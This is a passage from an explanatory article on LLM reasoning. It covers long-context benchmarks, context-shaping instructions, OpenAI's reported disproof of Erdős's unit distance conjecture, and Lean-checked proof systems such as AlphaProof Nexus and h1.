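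The researchers tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces. The tasks were answering questions about a body of code (CodeQA), combining facts from 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), sorting and counting entries in a long list (OOLONG), and finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition (OOLONG-Pairs). Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Prompt stored, no calls on pieces | Prompt stored, with calls |
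|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its 272,000-token context. The OOLONG-Pairs lists did fit, but a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, far too many to compare one by one in writing. A few lines of code can loop over all of them, so much of the gain on that test came from running code. Calling the model on pieces of the input helped most on the two OOLONG tests, where a model has to judge what each entry means.

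The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using this method. Its scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28%, although the training examples came from unrelated tasks.

### Instructions that stop helping

Results from context shaping can depend heavily on the instructions, just as results from the 2022 prompts could change sharply with a few words. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of linked parts, storing the prompt as a variable raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab kept the same model and tools but added hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%.

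A context that works well for one model may work less well for another. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats the playbook procedure as one of many possible rules for building a context and has an agent improve the rule. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. When the researchers moved contexts from strong models to weak ones, performance dropped, though by 4–7% less than with earlier methods.

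Instructions can go out of date as models improve. Raschka advises users of coding agents to archive or rewrite some of their old instruction files, because a detailed procedure could keep a newer model from finding a better one. This is practical advice rather than a measured result, and he still recommends such files for work that a model would otherwise have to figure out again each time.

### A disproof without a proof assistant

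The strongest evidence for leaving the inference to the model comes from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more pairs.

As OpenAI (2026) announced in May, one of its internal models disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was built for general-purpose reasoning, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search for proofs. It received the problem as part of a test on a collection of Erdős's problems.

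The proof starts from the grid. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when the difference between their numbers has absolute value 1. The model replaced these numbers with number systems that contain many more such differences, and used more complex systems as the number of points increased.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to a line they quote from the chain of thought, the enormous complexity of some arrangements might be a source of counterexamples, and "number fields deserve a closer look". The finished proof uses this idea,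 so at least part of the chain of thought is relevant to the result.

Outsiders can't tell how closely the published chain follows the original. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain, but Quanta notes that two experts used Codex to produce a rewritten summary. Even the shortened version has more than 75,000 words, according to 南 (2026) in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the reviewers, acknowledged that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step the model presents. The disproof therefore shows that a model can find a long, valid argument without a proof assistant, but it doesn't show how much of the work took place in the text.

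### Did the model retrieve the disproof?

The disproof partly fits Kambhampati's account. Alon and colleagues trace its main ingredients to earlier papers in number theory. Thomas Bloom thinks people missed it because few mathematicians would both know that theory and spend a long time trying to disprove a conjecture most experts believed. The model could draw on the theory and keep working on a disproof. But nobody had published this combination of ideas, so the model can't have retrieved the whole argument.

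Gowers offers a way to measure how far such a proof lies from what experts know. Imagine the shortest string of hints, k bits long, that would let an expert reconstruct the proof in time t. The proof's difficulty is then roughly:

2ᵏ + t

The term 2ᵏ appears because an expert without hints could try every possible string. Ten bits allow 1,024 strings, and 40 bits allow more than a trillion. The hint "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because so few people expected one. He guesses that the full string for this disproof is fairly short, and much shorter than the string for the best-known proof about a related Erdős problem. On this measure, retrieval and invention are two ends of a scale, and a proof that needed a long string of hints would be harder for Kambhampati to explain.

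### What Lean adds

AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, shapes a language model's context by adding errors from a proof checker. The model writes a proof in Lean, whose core program checks every step against the stated theorem. The model then uses any errors to revise the proof. According to *Eureka* (2026), the system resolved nine open Erdős problems, and a basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest ones.

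In Nexus, Lean only checks the model's proposals, like the verifier in an LLM-Modulo loop, so the model has to supply the ideas, as in the unit distance disproof. Unlike in that disproof, the model gets feedback from Lean on which steps fail while it works, and nobody has to check the reasoning by hand at the end.

That check is valuable because correct proofs can be rare among a model's attempts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that in an earlier DeepMind project on Erdős problems, only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". Expert mathematicians had to check OpenAI's disproof, and there are too few of them to read thousands of wrong proofs.

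Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Researchers at Meta found several mismatches when their system, h1, attempted a public collection of formal conjectures. For example, h1 disproved the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture because the person who formalised it had left out a condition.

### Agents use both

Many systems now combine the two approaches. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument for Erdős problem 728, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) then translated the proof back into ordinary mathematics. GPT-5.2 Pro could argue freely because Lean checked that each step of the formal proof followed.

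An agent's context contains the model's own steps, its tool calls and their results. Kambhampati's group argues that only the model needs to be able to interpret its steps, but the tools must be able to interpret its calls. A call can also have irreversible effects, such as a payment, so it needs a check before it runs.

The system in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) combines outside logic, provided by Lean, with context shaping in one loop. The model edits a Lean file and sees the errors after every change. When it submits a proof that fails the final check, a language model summarizes the verified progress and the lessons from failed attempts. The main model then starts again from that summary and the current file. One successful attempt went through 1,123 such summaries. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 problems listed as open.

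### How much credit does the software deserve?

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models work partly because ordinary software often guides them and checks their output, and Melanie Mitchell made the same point. The h1 results support only part of this. Many theorem-proving systems have a human-designed plan that sets when the model outlines a proof, splits it up or hands parts to other agents. h1 has no such plan, yet it often did as well as those systems or better.

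h1 solved 598 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench in single attempts, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which assigns separate agents to different parts of a proof, solved 597 with the same model, at $1.47 per problem and with up to four attempts. h1 also achieved a better balance of cost and success than the full AlphaProof Nexus system on five open Erdős problems when both used the same model.

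But a simple loop alone is not enough. With Claude Opus 4.5, h1 solved seven of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while a system built on Claude Code solved four with the same model. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Opus 4.5 in another simple loop, but better than Opus 4.5 in h1 for the same budget. Moalla and colleagues conclude that an efficient connection to Lean largely determines both cost and success. They give much of the credit to fast, reliable feedback, and less to detailed plans than the designers of those plans did.

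Better models have also made a large difference inside the same software. On 100 research conjectures that people had already solved, h1 needed a budget of $25 per problem to solve 66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than $9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The contributions of the model and the software are hard to separate completely because, as Raschka points out, developers usually train a model with one main set of surrounding software in mind. A test in different software can therefore understate the model's ability.

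These comparisons can't settle the disagreement between Bubeck and Kambhampati, because every system in them used Lean. A direct test would give one model the same open problems with and without Lean, at equal cost, and have experts check every proof it wrote without Lean.
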